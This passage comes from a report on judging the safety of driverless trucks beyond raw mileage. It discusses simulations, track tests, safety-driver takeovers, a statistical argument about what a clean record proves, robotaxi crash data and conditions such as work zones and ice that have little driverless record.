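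The simulation must also reproduce what the sensors would have detected. Uber's car in Tempe detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. A simulation that gave her location directly to the software would have missed that fault. Outsiders would need to know how the developer modeled the sensors and the other drivers, and whether it had already adjusted the software using the same crashes. The test would be strongest if an outside group chose crashes that the developer had never seen.

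### Track tests and takeovers

Track tests use real sensors and brakes, and engineers can repeat a rare event as often as they like. The rule of three also applies to encounters instead of miles. If a truck stops for a figure lying in its lane 60 times in a row, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/60, or 5 percent per encounter.

That is a modest result, but it can support a strong claim when the event is rare. If a truck meets a person in its lane once every 500,000 miles and fails 5 percent of the time, it hits someone once every 10 million miles. Sixty tests can then establish a limit that would otherwise take 30 million miles of driving without hitting anyone. The calculation depends on knowing how often the event happens and on making the tests as difficult as real encounters, because a person in dark clothes in the rain is harder to see than a dummy on dry pavement at noon.

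Takeovers by safety drivers are another source of evidence. They happen more often than crashes, so a company can learn from them sooner. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak's trucks were completing the trip on Interstate 45 without the person aboard taking control. The magazine calls that person a safety observer, but this report uses "safety driver" for anyone aboard who is there to take over.

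A longer run of trips without a takeover is stronger evidence. A hundred such trips of about 220 miles each would total 22,000 miles, which puts the upper limit on the takeover rate at one every 7,300 miles. A truck driving 4,000 miles a week could still need help about every two weeks.

Many takeovers would not have ended in a crash, because careful drivers step in early. Simulations of what would have happened without the takeover have the usual weaknesses of simulations. The count also depends on a company's instructions, since telling drivers to wait longer reduces takeovers but increases risk. A trend within one company is therefore fairly good evidence if its instructions stay the same, but a comparison between companies is usually poor evidence.

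Developers keep most of this material. The public gets summaries and selected examples, and NHTSA gets crash reports. California's motor vehicle department will receive more than either.

### How far the case against mileage succeeds

Developers argue, with good reason, that mileage alone is the wrong test. Kalra and Paddock reached much the same conclusion, finding that nobody could drive far enough before deployment to demonstrate a low death rate. They called for new testing methods and for regulations that adapt as evidence arrives. Developers were already looking for other measures in the summer of 2017, when Uber asked RAND to help create a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles.

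In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, written to an engineers' mailing list, a safety researcher objected that the original calculation considers only a vehicle's miles. Because nobody would develop a vehicle "without abundant precautions," the researcher argued, it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The researcher still found the simple calculation useful for exposing claims of great safety that rest on far too little evidence.

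An example with invented figures shows how much driving can add to engineering evidence. Suppose the engineering evidence leaves an assessor 90 percent sure that a truck crashes once every 2 million miles on average, with a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault makes it crash once every 200,000. The truck would have a 78 percent chance of completing 500,000 miles without a crash if it had no fault, but only an 8 percent chance if it did. A clean record would therefore cut the chance of the fault from 10 percent to about 1 percent, a large improvement from a distance that is rather short by the rule of three.

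Now suppose the fault affects only fatal crashes and raises them from one every 100 million miles to one every 10 million. A truck would almost certainly drive 500,000 miles without killing anyone, with or without the fault. That record would lower the chance that the truck has the fault only from 10 percent to 9.6 percent, so the assessor would depend almost entirely on the engineering evidence.

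The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who demands 275 million miles before a truck may run without a driver, but a company still can't use half a million miles as proof that its trucks save lives. Disclosure also matters more if confidence comes mainly from safety cases, simulations and track tests, because somebody outside the company needs to examine them. A developer can't reasonably dismiss the public mileage figures as the wrong test and then withhold this other evidence.

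### What robotaxis can tell us about trucks

Driverless cars have a much longer record than driverless trucks. Among light-vehicle crashes in the NHTSA data, the share with no safety driver rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025. The truck record still comes mostly from supervised driving.

These crashes, however, happened in conditions very different from hauling freight on an interstate at 65 mph. The speed limit where the cars crashed averaged 30 mph, and in about 60 percent of the crashes with the automated driving system engaged, the automated vehicle was stopped. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents the same data with examples that include passengers opening a door into passing traffic and cars reversing in parking lots.

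The energy of a moving vehicle grows with its weight and with the square of its speed, so a full tractor-trailer at 65 mph carries more than 90 times the energy of a car at 30 mph. A robotaxi can often stop safely in its lane when its software cannot work out what to do, but a driverless truck cannot.

A study that found robotaxis much safer than human drivers would show that an ADS can outperform people in real traffic, which would make it more believable that one could do so in a truck. It could also provide a model for comparing driverless trucks with human drivers, by matching roads, hours and types of crash. But the result would apply only to that company's software in the cities studied. Aurora's and Kodiak's trucks run different systems, and neither company can use another's miles as evidence that its own trucks are safe.

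Espeland's presentation includes the caveat that "no safety claims are being made" about its data. NHTSA had found that driverless crashes increased as driverless mileage grew, which would be expected whether the cars were safe or dangerous.

### Conditions with little or no driverless record

Averages over half a million miles hide how few of those miles involved anything difficult. Several conditions have barely featured in the driverless highway record:

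- Aurora excluded icy roads from its driverless domain at launch, and its routes run through the southern states, where snow is rare.
- In May 2026, it was still validating severe rain and the full range of complicated construction zones. A long work zone can combine shifted lanes, missing markings and workers close to traffic.
- A front tire that bursts at 65 mph can pull a loaded truck sideways within moments. A company can stage this on a track, but few trucks will experience it in half a million miles.
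- Debris is common enough on highways, but it varies endlessly. Espeland describes an automated car that ran over a piece that lodged in its wheel well and caught fire.
- After a collision, a truck must recognize that it has been hit, stop somewhere safe and get help. In Aurora's sideswipe, the vehicle operator did the driving after the impact. Aurora says the ADS would do it alone in an empty cab.

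For these conditions, the number of encounters is more useful than the number of miles. A truck that has passed through 30 long work zones without trouble could still have a failure rate as high as 10 percent per zone, which is far too high for regular service. After 3,000 zones without trouble, the upper limit would be 0.1 percent. Companies could publish these counts without revealing how their software works, and a state could ask for them before letting trucks run through a northern winter with nobody aboard.
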